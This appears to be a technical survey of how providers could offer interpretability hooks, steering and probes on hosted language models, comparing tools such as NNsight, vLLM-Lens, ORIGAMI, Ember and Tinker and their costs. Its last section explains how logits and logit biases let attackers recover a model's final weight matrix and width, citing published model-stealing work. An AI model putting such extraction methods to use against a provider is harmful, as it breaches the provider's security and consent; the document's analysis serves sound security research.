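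The researcher builds the graph by writing ordinary-looking expressions inside a marked block of Python. NNsight records them without running them, and it can check that the arrays have compatible shapes before sending anything. It then converts the graph to JSON, a plain-text data format, and sends it to NDIF. If the model spans several GPUs, each one receives the whole graph and applies it to its own slice of the model. NDIF returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

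A list of operations is much easier for a server to check than a program, because the server can refuse any operation it doesn't recognise. Such a list can still support many kinds of experiment. NNsight covers 217 basic operations of PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write neural networks, and these are enough for patching, gradients, altered attention mechanisms and small training loops. The experiment's operations are added to the model's calculation for one run and leave the model itself unchanged, so they don't affect the next user.

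Approving each operation separately doesn't make every combination safe. Suppose X holds a million activations of 10,000 numbers each, one per row. To fit a least-squares probe, a researcher needs XᵀX, which has 100 million entries. XXᵀ uses the same two operations with the factors reversed, but it has a trillion entries, which take two terabytes at two bytes each. One such request could crash a shared model for everyone, so the server also has to limit memory and running time.

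Calls to the model's own components need limits too. A researcher who applies the logit lens passes an activation through the model's final matrix. The same operation lets a user copy that matrix one column at a time, by passing in vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. NDIF's hosted models are open-weight, so this does no harm there.

NDIF also relies on Hugging Face, the site where most people download open-weight models, to control who may use a model. Before sending a request, a user needs the model's skeleton (a version without the weights), and the model's publisher decides on Hugging Face who may have it.

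### How the graph design worked in practice

Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (*eDIF*, 2025) installed the same software at the Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. In May and June 2025 they ran a six-week pilot with 16 researchers from seven European countries, chosen from 29 applicants. The participants mostly used activation patching and the logit lens on GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and occasionally a 70-billion-parameter version. On the busiest day the server received more than 700 requests.

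The server handled most requests, but models sometimes froze, and some that spanned several GPUs crashed when experiments accessed shared weights. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. Participants asked for a ready-made function to extract activations, and for a way to chain steps into one job, such as selecting the strongest activations and then training a probe on them. Some also wanted support for training SAEs on the server. The graph can already express much of this, so the long downloads suggest that a flexible interface does little to reduce data transfer unless it also makes working on the server easy.

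Among participants who gave feedback, about half estimated that the service saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50%, and one estimated more than 50%. These shares are consistent with six respondents, too few to infer much about the other ten participants. The pilot was also a weak test of security because the organisers chose every user. They listed user roles and quotas as future work.

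lmprobe, a library for training probes, can use NDIF to collect activations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model if the user changes two settings. According to lmprobe's documentation, NDIF accepts only users based in the United States, and the remote option is not yet fully tested.

The library has since moved away from the presentation in the 2024 paper. Version 0.8.4 of nnsight, from November 2026, lets researchers write ordinary Python that runs interleaved with the model's forward pass. An experiment can loop over the tokens of an answer and collect values in a list as it goes. The running experiment looks like this:

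```
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    layer = model.model.layers[40]
    s = (layer.output[0, -1] @ w).save()
    layer.output[:] = layer.output + 4 * v
    z = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    D = (z[TRUE] - z[FALSE]).save()
```

This style is easier to write and probably easier to debug. vLLM-Lens's developers, who built a rival tool, found the graphs hard to debug. But if a server executes the Python directly, it can no longer rely on a list of approved tensor operations. It would have to confine the code, for example by running it without access to the disk or the network, as a provider would with Garçon. A company adopting the design would therefore have to choose which version to use.

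### A fixed menu inside the inference engine

The simplest way to avoid running a researcher's code is to write all the hooks in advance. vLLM-Lens, an open-source plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, does this for vLLM, a standard inference engine. A researcher sends an ordinary request for text with extra fields that contain names and numbers but no code. One field selects the layers at which to return the residual stream, and another holds steering vectors.

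For the running experiment, the researcher requests layer 40, supplies 4v, and receives an answer and the activations. The researcher calculates s on their own computer. D is the difference between the engine's ordinary log-probabilities for the two words.

The plugin offers hooks only for the residual stream. A researcher who wants attention patterns has to persuade the server's operator to add a hook for them. The developers describe the plugin as small and easy to extend. They are also working on a Garçon-style interface, which would again require operators to trust users.

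For each request, the provider mainly has to check that the layer exists and that the vector has the right length and contains no infinite values. Keeping users separate is harder, because an inference engine puts the tokens of many requests in one array. If Ana's request has five tokens and Ben's has three, rows 1 to 5 belong to Ana and rows 6 to 8 to Ben, and the arrangement changes as the engine adds and finishes requests. The plugin reads the engine's record of where each request starts and applies each hook only to the matching rows. If the record were off by one row, Ana's vector could steer Ben's first token, and neither would get an error message.

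ORIGAMI, the system that Blum and colleagues built for vLLM, offers a larger set of options. Users write short declarations that specify whether a hook reads, writes or writes under a condition, which layers it acts on, and where in each layer. They can choose from eight kinds of place, including the points before and after the attention step and the MLP, the attention scores, and the router in a mixture-of-experts model. A library of 15 GPU programs, called kernels, does the arithmetic and covers all 20 methods in Blum and colleagues' survey. A compiler builds the declarations into the vLLM engine.

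The compiler rejects a declaration that

- names a kernel that isn't in the library;
- leaves out an argument that a kernel needs, or supplies one of the wrong type;
- refers to a place that the model doesn't have;
- makes a write depend on a condition from the same layer or a later one.

The last check enforces the same order of cause and effect as NNsight's rule against cycles.

These checks catch malformed hooks, but not hooks that do something the researcher didn't intend. When two hooks act on the same layer, ORIGAMI runs them in the order in which the operator listed them. Suppose the operator lists the steering hook before the probe. The probe then reads h + 4v instead of h, and its score becomes

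w · (h + 4v) = s + 4(w · v).

If w · v is 0.5, every score is 2 too high. The compiler would not report an error, because either order of the hooks is a legitimate experiment. With Garçon or NNsight, the researcher sets the order in the code, but a customer who selects hooks from a menu would need the provider to document it.

ORIGAMI returns attention scores only when they exceed a threshold τ. Each token's scores in a head add up to one, so at most 1/τ of them can pass, or 100 when τ = 0.01. The hook reserves limited memory for candidate scores and marks the output as incomplete if that memory runs out. Without the mark, a researcher could mistake a missing score for a low one.

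Blum and colleagues designed ORIGAMI for the people who run a model, and outside researchers would find it restrictive. The operator builds the hooks, including their vectors, into the engine before it starts serving, and each request can then switch them on or off. A researcher with a new vector would have to ask the operator to rebuild the engine. An operator can register new kernels, but the compiler doesn't verify that they are safe to run, and ORIGAMI doesn't strictly isolate one hook's memory from another's, so for now safety depends on the operator trusting whoever wrote the kernels.

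### Named features: Ember

Ember, which Goodfire launched in late 2024, gave customers SAE features instead of raw activations. Goodfire described it as the first hosted interpretability API and offered it for two open-weight Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The SAE broke down the model's activations into features with readable labels, such as "conciseness". Customers made a variant of the model by turning features up or down, then sent it prompts in the format of OpenAI's API.

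Goodfire's customers could find features by searching the labels, comparing two sets of examples, or describing the behaviour they wanted and letting a tool called Auto Steer choose the features and their strengths. They could also make one feature depend on another. One Goodfire demonstration raised the model's refusal feature whenever a jailbreak pattern appeared. Another used three features ("partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion") in a decision tree that classified financial news by sentiment with 75% accuracy.

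The running experiment can't be reproduced exactly here. The researcher can't send v and would have to look for a feature with a similar direction d. If the closest one has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v, then 1 − 0.6² = 64% of d's squared length lies in directions the researcher didn't choose. The probe has the same problem, because a feature or a combination of features has to replace w. The experiment would still run, but it would test a different hypothesis. Random vectors, a usual control for steering, aren't in the catalogue either, although a researcher could steer with unrelated features instead.

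In return, the provider can inspect the whole interface in advance, since the list of features is finite. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* describes how the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, filtered user inputs and model outputs, and invited safety researchers to apply for access to the removed features. Researchers studying misuse need those features most, so the application process matters more to them than the API.

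A catalogue of SAE features also depends on accurate labels. If a feature labelled "conciseness" also responds to something else, such as bullet points, a customer who turns it up will get effects the label didn't suggest. A researcher who has only the features can look at more examples, but needs the raw activations to train a separate probe for conciseness, compare it with the feature, and find out what the SAE has missed.

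It's unclear whether researchers can still sign up for Ember. API Evangelist's directory entry *Goodfire* reported in July 2026 that the company was consolidating this work into Silico, a platform that also covers life sciences.

### Keeping the researcher's code at home: Tinker

Tinker, a Thinking Machines service for fine-tuning open-weight models, by contrast gives customers a lot of flexibility without running their code beside the weights. The training loop runs on the customer's own computer and calls a few provider-written functions on the server, which compute gradients for a batch of text, update the weights and generate samples.

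This arrangement can support even a loss function that the provider has never seen. Let ℓ(1), …, ℓ(n) be the log-probabilities the model gives to n tokens, and let L be any loss calculated from them. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights θ is

∂L/∂θ = Σ c(i) · ∂ℓ(i)/∂θ, with c(i) = ∂L/∂ℓ(i).

The server sends the log-probabilities ℓ(i) to the customer's computer, which uses the customer's formula to calculate the numbers c(i) and sends back only those numbers. The server then calculates the gradient of Σ c(i) ℓ(i), treating each c(i) as a constant.

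Researchers could run hooks on their own machines if the server paused at layer 40, sent them the residual stream and waited for an edited version. Petals, a system that spreads a model over many volunteers' computers, supports experiments like this. For 1,000 tokens, one layer of a stream with 10,000 dimensions takes up 20 MB in each direction, compared with 4 KB for log-probabilities at four bytes each. The server would also have to pause for every token it generates, which would add 25 seconds of waiting to a 500-token answer at 50 milliseconds per round trip. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF, which edits activations on the server, was much faster than Petals at activation patching. Sending the stream would also give the researcher every activation in it, which the provider may want to keep private.

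Tinker's approach suits training much better than interpretability, because a customer training a model needs only a few numbers per token from the server, while an interpretability researcher often wants to work on the largest tensors the model computes.

The table compares the systems on the running experiment, using the same stream size, a 1,000-token prompt and vectors stored at four bytes per number.

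| System | What the researcher sends | What comes back | Who wrote the code beside the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garçon | A Python function with w and v, about 80 KB | s and the logits | The researcher |
| NNsight and NDIF, 2024 design | A list of operations with w and v, about 80 KB | s and D | The provider wrote the operations; the researcher arranged them |
| vLLM-Lens | A layer number and 4v, about 40 KB | 20 MB of activations before compression, and log-probabilities | The provider |
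| ORIGAMI | A choice of installed hooks | s and log-probabilities | The provider |
| Ember | Names and strengths of features | Text and feature strengths, for an approximate version of the experiment | The provider |
| Tinker | Text and training instructions | Log-probabilities; it has no hooks, so it can't run the experiment | The provider |

### The price of another operation

A provider can widen the range of experiments by adding operations, but each one gives attackers another way into the server and has to be tested in combination with the rest. ORIGAMI's three kinds of access and eight kinds of place make 24 kinds of hook, if every combination makes sense, and 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs of different kinds that could be used in the same run. A ninth place would add three kinds of hook and 75 pairs. The pairs also have to work with the inference engine's speed optimizations and with models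 that span several GPUs.

Some of these interactions have already caused problems. The crashes in the European pilot happened when experiments accessed the shared weights of models running on several GPUs. ORIGAMI has a problem with prefix caching, in which the engine stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for other requests that begin the same way. If the stored work came from a steered run, an unsteered request would inherit part of the steering. Blum and colleagues don't yet support different hooks on requests that share a cached beginning, but a basic steering experiment runs the same prompt with and without the vector. Unless the provider kept the caches separate or switched off the reuse, steering could contaminate the control run and make the vector's effect look smaller than it is.

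Much of the common work on the residual stream, such as removing a direction, steering conditionally and fitting difference-of-means or least-squares probes, takes little more than sums, products, comparisons and a linear solver. A list of perhaps a dozen operations would therefore cover a good share of residual-stream methods, and it would be much easier to test than a list of 217. Gradients, attention patterns and attention probes would require more.

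### Could a closed provider adopt the graph?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of access to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation of their work. They encourage companies to fix this by adopting the NNsight design, which they consider technically feasible because it already accounts for commercial providers wanting to keep their weights secret.

A participant in the October 2025 discussion of hooks made the main argument against accepting submitted code. The participant had talked to NNsight's engineers, who thought there was little risk of malicious code because the permitted operations were so simple. But accepting any code still gives attackers far more to work with than accepting none, and the participant thought a company might reasonably decide that the research wasn't worth the risk. Tinker came up in the same discussion as an example of a service that is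 much easier to secure because it never runs its customers' code.

NDIF's record can't settle the disagreement. Its models are open-weight and already available for download, so attackers have had little reason to steal them, and a lack of thefts would not show that the design can protect a model worth billions of dollars. A closed provider would also have to change parts of the system that are harmless for open models. It couldn't give users the model's skeleton, which would reveal the number and sizes of its layers. It would have to stop users from reading the copy of the weights that NDIF lets them work with, and from passing vectors of their choice through the model's components.

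The objection is much weaker against a menu, because a steering vector in a request is only data. But to get a single probe score from a menu like that of vLLM-Lens, a researcher has to download 20 MB of raw activations, whereas a graph computes the score on the server and returns four bytes. A provider that refuses to run researchers' operations must therefore either release more data or write every calculation itself, as ORIGAMI's developers did.

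A closed provider worried about both risks could start with a graph limited to about a dozen operations on the residual stream, with no access to weights or components, strict memory limits and only small outputs. Researchers could fit simple probes, remove directions and steer conditionally with their own vectors. If a method, such as a new pooling rule, needed another operation, they would have to wait for the provider to add it, so the pace of some research would depend on how quickly the provider responded.

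## What hooks cost inside a production inference engine

When Blum and colleagues used NNsight to steer a single layer, the time between generated tokens more than doubled. The steering itself takes very little arithmetic. With a residual stream of 10,000 numbers, it takes 10,000 additions per token, while a model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion operations to process that token. Most of the slowdown comes from hooks interfering with inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang. These engines rearrange, skip and pre-record parts of the model's computation to keep the GPUs busy, and a hook written for one prompt at a time can fail under each of these optimisations.

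### Prefill and decode

An engine handles each request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values, the vectors that later tokens need for attention, in a KV cache. During decode, it generates one token at a time and reads the whole cache at every step. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains that the speed of arithmetic limits prefill, while the speed of reading from memory limits decode.

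A 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer takes one prefill pass, which also produces the first answer token, and 499 decode passes. A hook that delays every pass by half a millisecond adds 0.5 milliseconds to prefill and about 250 milliseconds to decode. If a decode pass normally takes 7 milliseconds, the answer arrives about 7% more slowly. Prefill is more sensitive to the volume of data, because one pass produces 1,000 activations per layer and the hook has to store them.

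Researchers who only want to read activations don't need hooks during decode. They can let the model write its answers at full speed, then submit the finished text as a prompt and collect the activations during prefill. Steering the answers requires a hook during decode.

Giving each user a different intervention also adds the most overhead during decode. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied small trained edits to a model's weights or residual stream, with a separate edit for each user. At prefill the engine loads a user's edit once and applies it to the whole prompt, but at decode it must reload the edit for every new token. With 512 different edits on Llama 3.1 70B, editing the residual stream only at prompt tokens gave 1.9 times the throughput of vLLM's standard method, which adjusts the weights at every token.

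A research service couldn't adopt this shortcut of editing only at the prompt tokens without changing its users' experiments. After reinforcement learning on school maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 60% of the test problems with residual-stream edits at only the prompt tokens, and 67% with edits at every token.

### Tokens from many users in one array

Continuous batching mixes the tokens of all current requests in one array and rearranges them for every pass, so a hook has to keep track of which rows belong to which user.

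In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when this bookkeeping fails. Their system, LMSM, runs probes inside vLLM and blocks an answer if the scores are too high. When they removed the code that ties scores to request identifiers and clears them for each new request, the engine released 878 answers to harmful prompts that it would otherwise have blocked. With the code in place, they found no misattributed scores in about 37,500 test cases. Blum and colleagues' ORIGAMI uses a table with one bit for each pair of request and hook. The engine refills the table before every pass, and each hook acts only on rows whose bit is set.

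Batching also adds a little numerical noise, because the values the GPU computes for one request can depend slightly on which other requests share the pass. A researcher who sends the same prompt twice may get slightly different activations, which matters if the effect under study is small. vLLM has a mode that removes this dependence but somewhat reduces throughput, and Zhang and colleagues could use it with only one of their two test models.

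Long prompts need more bookkeeping because chunked prefill splits them into pieces so they don't delay other requests. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, a 10,000-token prompt takes three passes of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,808 tokens. A hook that saves the last row of each pass would return activations for tokens 4,096, 8,192 and 10,000, and only the third is the end of the prompt. Averaging the three chunks' means would give the short last chunk too much weight. A correct hook records where each chunk starts and, for averages, keeps a running sum and count for each request until the prompt ends.

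### Skipped tokens

Prefix caching saves work when prompts begin the same way. vLLM divides the KV cache into blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and computes an identifier for each one. According to *Requests of a Feather Must Flock Together* (2026), the identifier depends on the block's own tokens and on the identifiers of the blocks before it, so two blocks match only if everything before them matches too. When a new block matches a stored one, the engine reuses the stored block.

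Suppose a researcher asks for the residual stream activations of a 1,000-token prompt that the engine has recently processed. The cache holds 62 full blocks, or 992 tokens, so the engine computes only the last eight. The hook returns eight vectors instead of 1,000, and the cache can't supply the rest because it stores only keys and values.

Probes that read only the last prompt token still work with prefix caching, since vLLM always computes that token, so Zhang and colleagues designed their prompt probes to read it. A hook that needs every token has to bypass the cache. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues switched prefix caching off for their benchmarks, so their throughput figures don't measure how much a busy service would lose by turning it off.

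The chain of identifiers could also keep steered runs from contaminating ordinary ones through the cache. If the engine included a code for the vector, its strength and its layer in the first block's identifier, every later identifier would change too, and steered and ordinary runs could never share a block. Testing 100 vectors on one prompt would then take 100 full prefills. Adding a vector after layer 40 of an 80-layer model leaves the keys and values of the first 40 layers unchanged, so half of that work is redundant, but the engine can't reuse part of a vLLM block, which covers all layers.

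### Models split across GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix and computes part of a layer's output, and the GPUs then add their parts together. If two GPUs compute 3 and 5 as their parts of one number, a hook before the addition saves 3 on one GPU and 5 on the other, while a hook after it saves 8 on both.

Position matters even more for steering. If each of eight GPUs adds 4v before the parts are combined, the result contains 32v. Once the parts are combined, every GPU has to add 4v to its own copy of the stream, or the copies will no longer agree. vLLM-Lens therefore steers on every GPU but captures activations on only one. DMI-Lib, by Yu, Xiong and colleagues (*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, 2026), instead has each GPU export whatever it holds, labeled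 with its position, and the user reassembles the pieces later.

vLLM also stores the residual stream as two separate tensors whose sum is the stream, as *VERS* (2026) points out. A hook that adds a vector can add it to either tensor. But a hook that reads only one gets the wrong activation, and a hook that removes a direction from only one leaves the other's share in place. *VERS*, which steers reasoning models, therefore edits the sum.

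*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, April 2026) combines the logit lens and steering with tensor parallelism on four GPUs. The tool saves the newest token's activations at each step and converts them into scores for every word in the vocabulary only after the answer is complete. For a 1,500-token answer from Llama 3.1 70B, one kind of activation from all 80 layers takes about 2 GB, much less than the full vocabulary scores would need.

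On the 8-billion-parameter model, Desai and colleagues report 20 to 25 tokens a second, up to 41 times as fast as an earlier tool that they adapted to the same GPUs. That tool reran the model for each layer, so the comparison shows the benefit of avoiding repeated runs, not the cost of adding hooks. The figures also need confirmation, because one results table still contains an instruction to replace dummy values with measurements, and the paper gives both 61 and 75 seconds for the same 1,500-token run.

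### Precompiled GPU graphs

Normally the CPU launches each GPU operation in turn. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) describes how vLLM avoids this overhead by running a dummy pass at startup and recording the exact sequence of GPU operations in a CUDA graph. vLLM then replays the graph with fixed array sizes and memory addresses, using a separate graph for each batch size.

Python hooks run on the CPU, and no Python code runs during the replay of a recorded graph, so a hook attached after the recording does nothing. The operator can switch to eager execution, in which the CPU starts every operation, but this is slow. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same probes on Qwen3-4B, vLLM kept 35 to 49% of its normal throughput with a Python hook and at least 96% with the probes built into the graph.

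A developer can build a hook into the graph by making the activation copy a GPU operation, which the engine records and replays with everything else. The copy goes to a fixed place in GPU memory. If the copy failed, the previous pass's activations would still be there, possibly from another user's prompt. LMSM therefore writes the number of the current pass next to the activations and checks it before using them. In a test, Zhang and colleagues removed the copying code after startup, and all 384 requests got a refusal instead of an unchecked answer. A research service could use the same check and return an error when it fails.

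ORIGAMI and DMI-Lib also put their hooks in the graph, so a researcher who wants a new kind of hook has to wait for the graph to be recorded again. Blum and colleagues found that a restart took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 60 seconds for larger ones such as Qwen3-32B, with about 70% of the time spent on recording. *Breaking the Ice* measured at most 1.8 seconds of recording for a 7-billion-parameter model, so the delay depends heavily on the setup. It also found that recording time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the number of batch sizes.

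Using a new steering vector needn't require a restart. IBM's plugin vLLM Hook builds steering into the graph by default, and Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *vLLM Hook v1* that a request can override the installed vector, layers and strength. Per-request overrides suit steering research better than ORIGAMI's preinstalled vectors.

### Attention scores that the GPU never stores

FlashAttention, the usual attention code in these engines, multiplies each small block of attention scores into the output and then discards the block. To expose the scores to a hook, an engine can save the queries and keys and recompute the scores for selected heads afterwards, as vLLM Hook does. Another option is to save the large scores before FlashAttention discards them.

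ORIGAMI's modified version, FlashInspect, does the latter. A token's final score is its share of a total that isn't known until the last block, so FlashInspect computes each token's share of the total so far and keeps the token if that share exceeds a threshold. Because the total can only grow, a token's share can only fall, so FlashInspect never discards a token that belongs in the final list.

Suppose three tokens contribute 2, 1 and 97 to the total, arrive one at a time, and the threshold is 5%. On arrival, their shares of the running total are 2/2, 1/3 and 97/100, so all three pass. Their final shares are 2%, 1% and 97%, so a second step removes the first two.

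Blum and colleagues tested FlashInspect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 16,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers. FlashInspect reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing the scores.

Reading an activation can also change the model's output slightly. GPU software often merges neighbouring operations, and a hook between them forces the GPU to write out an intermediate value, sometimes at lower precision. Yu and colleagues compared outputs with and without hooks on a small Qwen model. Hooks on queries and keys changed the output at 16-bit precision, while hooks on the residual stream and the MLP left it identical to the last bit.

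### Three billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

After a hook copies activations, the copy still has to move from the GPU to the CPU, and making the model wait for that transfer would cancel much of the benefit of a fast engine. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company solved this for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. To train an SAE, Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, which would have taken about a year to collect at 100 tokens a second.

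Goodfire's modified version of SGLang avoided two of the problems above. It processed only finished text, so it didn't need decode and could run without CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decode. It captured the residual stream just after the eight GPUs had combined their results, so it didn't have to reassemble the stream from pieces.

Each activation then went through a pipeline:

1. The hook copies the tensor to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is fast because the data stays on the GPU, and the model carries on.
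2. The hook adds a small record to a queue, saying where the copy is, which tokens it holds and how to tell when it is ready.
3. A separate CPU thread waits for the copy to finish and moves it to the computer's main memory.
4. Another thread separates the batch into individual documents, works out each token's original position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

One node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten nodes handled 140,000 a second and took about six hours to process 3 billion tokens. Goodfire estimates that a naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

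The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. Each node wrote about 150 MB a second, so compression and disk writing needed their own thread. An outside researcher would need about three days to download the activations over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, roughly 12 times as long as the model took to produce them. The harvest used about 480 GPU-hours, which a provider would have to pay for even if the activations never left its servers.

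Even a well-designed pipeline slows down when hooks produce data faster than the connection from GPU to CPU can carry it. In a test that ran only prefill, Yu and colleagues found that running the model with DMI-Lib and a small set of hooks was 13 to 32% slower than running the model alone. With all 325 hooks, including full attention patterns, the run took roughly seven to eight times as long. Users can choose fewer hooks, or let DMI-Lib skip some requests when the connection is full. In one test, skipping requests cut the added time from 692% to 56%. This may be acceptable for monitoring, but it could bias a research dataset because the skipped requests are not a random sample.

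vLLM has begun to offer this kind of extraction itself. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a post from the team behind DMI-Lib, describes a new feature that saves the activations of selected layers, along with the token identifiers, to files. A provider that runs vLLM could therefore offer basic activation reads without building a pipeline from scratch.

### What the benchmarks measured

The table compares each tool with the same engine without hooks.

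| Tool | What the hooks did | Setup | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGAMI | Nine steering, probing and attention methods, one at a time | vLLM at full load; four models with 8 to 123 billion parameters; two to eight A100 GPUs | 1.84% less throughput on average |
| LMSM | Probes or selected features, evaluated on the GPU | vLLM; two models with about 4 billion parameters; one H100 GPU | At most 3.6% less throughput |
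| DMI-Lib | Copied the residual stream at every layer to main memory | vLLM with requests arriving at random; three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters; one H100 GPU | About 6% more latency on average at moderate load |
| vLLM-Lens | Returned one layer's residual stream for every token | vLLM; 1,000 answers from OPT-30B; one GPU | About 20% slower |

These figures can't be used to rank the tools, because the tools did different amounts of work. ORIGAMI's probes return a few bytes per request, while vLLM-Lens returned a full activation for every token. Hooks also slow small models by a larger percentage, since the work per hook stays nearly constant while the model's own work grows with its size. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, similar probes reduced throughput by 3.6% on a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.6 to 1.4% on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

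Comparisons between tools need more caution, because each team tested its own tool. When Blum and colleagues steered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, ORIGAMI raised the time between tokens by 1.2%, NNsight by 154% and TransformerLens, a popular research library, by 443%. NNsight and TransformerLens ran eagerly rather than in a CUDA graph. EasySteer, a steering tool that can work inside the graph, was about as fast as ORIGAMI on the one simple method they compared, so most of ORIGAMI's advantage comes from using the graph, which other tools can also do.

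The vLLM-Lens developers found that their plugin was 10.6 times as fast as NNsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, but they had tuned the plugin on the cluster where they ran the tests. An unreleased version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. NNsight has since reached version 0.8.4, so the older comparisons probably overstate how slow it is now.

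DMI-Lib's comparison with vLLM Hook is out of date. At one request per second, Yu and colleagues measured a time to first token of 152 to 252 milliseconds with vLLM Hook and 12 to 34 milliseconds without it. Ko and colleagues have since moved vLLM Hook's hooks into the CUDA graph. They describe the remaining overhead during decode as small but give no figure.

ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares DMI-Lib with vLLM's extraction feature on the prefill phase of Qwen3-4B. With one prompt at a time, DMI-Lib reduced throughput by 14%, while vLLM's feature reduced it by 20%. DMI-Lib's advantage was much larger with bigger batches. The 14% is more than twice DMI-Lib's average overhead in live serving, which shows how much a result depends on whether the test includes decode.

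SAEs require far more computation than probes or steering, because an SAE multiplies each activation by a matrix with many thousands of rows. In Blum and colleagues' tests, an SAE on one layer raised the time between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1%. SAEs on five layers raised it by 13.5 to 42.8% and cut throughput by up to 29.9%.

Part of that loss comes from memory. Five SAEs for Llama-3.1-70B took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, which left less room for the KV cache and reduced the number of requests the engine could handle at once from 50 to about 35. ORIGAMI can switch the SAEs off and return their memory to the cache without restarting. If users need only a few known features, a provider can avoid most of the overhead by computing just those. LMSM, for example, reads 15 of an SAE's 262,144 features.

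Hooks can also work on trillion-parameter models. The vLLM-Lens developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations on Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs. That is about 1.2 GPU-hours, so a typical probing study would take little compute even on a model this large.

### Problems that remain

No system yet safely isolates different researchers' hooks from one another on a single running copy of a model. LMSM separates the data of different requests, but it assumes that the operator has chosen every hook and that none is malicious. ORIGAMI also relies on trusted hooks. GPU programs in the same process normally share memory, so a faulty or malicious program could read another user's activations.

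Neither system fully supports prefix caching when requests use different hooks. Few teams have tested how hooks conflict with some other optimisations. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so a hook could record activations for draft tokens that never appear in the answer. LMSM doesn't support speculative decoding or any way of splitting a model across GPUs, and Lanpouthakoun and colleagues haven't tested their system with speculative decoding.

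Blum and colleagues place hooks by hand for each new model architecture, though they call this relatively straightforward. Zhang and colleagues have so far confirmed only for Gemma 3 that LMSM reads a layer's output correctly. Engines also change quickly. The three teams tested their tools on vLLM versions 0.11, 0.17 and 0.19, and a provider would have to recheck its hooks after each upgrade. All these measurements come from open-source software on Nvidia GPUs, so a company with its own engine or other chips would have to repeat much of the engineering.

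### Who pays

The provider pays for the engineering, the extra GPU time and any storage. Other customers' requests may also slow down, because all requests in a batch move through the model together. If one researcher switched on SAEs at five layers, everyone sharing that copy of the model could wait up to 43% longer for each token.

A provider can prevent this by sending research requests to separate copies of the model. That may also be cheaper than running hooks on all traffic. Making up a 1.84% throughput loss across 1,000 GPUs would take about 19 more GPUs, while Goodfire ran a trillion-parameter model on eight. Separate copies would also keep researchers' steering out of customers' caches. Researchers would still share those copies with one another, and the provider would pay for the GPUs even when they were idle.

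## What exposed activations reveal about the model and its users

Activations carry information about the weights that produced them, the size of the model and the text it was processing, so a company that can afford the GPUs for a research service may still refuse to offer one. How much an API discloses depends on which points the hooks can reach and what the server sends back.

### The final layer's weights

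A layer's weights turn its inputs into its outputs, so someone who sees both can work backwards towards the weights. This is easiest at the final layer, which only multiplies. A token's logit is z · u(t), where z is the last activation after rescaling and u(t) is the token's weight vector. Suppose these vectors have two entries, and a user sees that z = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1) both give a logit of 5. The only solution is u(t) = (1, 2). If the vectors have 10,000 entries, 10,000 independent activations determine u(t), and the same activations work for every other token. A service that returned z together with all the logits would reveal the layer's whole weight matrix.

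The logits alone disclose much of it. Put the logits for many prompts in the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = UZ, where U has one weight vector per row and Z has one final activation per column. A column of Q may have 100,000 entries, but the columns can vary in only d independent ways, where d is the length of z. Someone with more than d columns can therefore count the ways and learn d. They can also split Q into two factors, though not uniquely, because

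Q = UZ = (UG)(G⁻¹Z)

for every invertible d × d matrix G. They obtain UG without knowing G.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this worked on commercial models. At the time, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's logit, which together made it possible to work out the remaining logits. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the final matrices of ada and babbage, up to the unknown G, for less than $20, and learned that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering that model's full matrix would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version.

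OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Accounts of the restrictions differ. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers now return the log-probability of only the chosen token and no longer accept logit biases. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) describe two OpenAI interfaces that still accepted them in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists documented limits of 20 log-probabilities per token for OpenAI and Gemini and five for Alibaba's Qwen. The rules vary between companies and between models from the same company, which may explain the disagreement.

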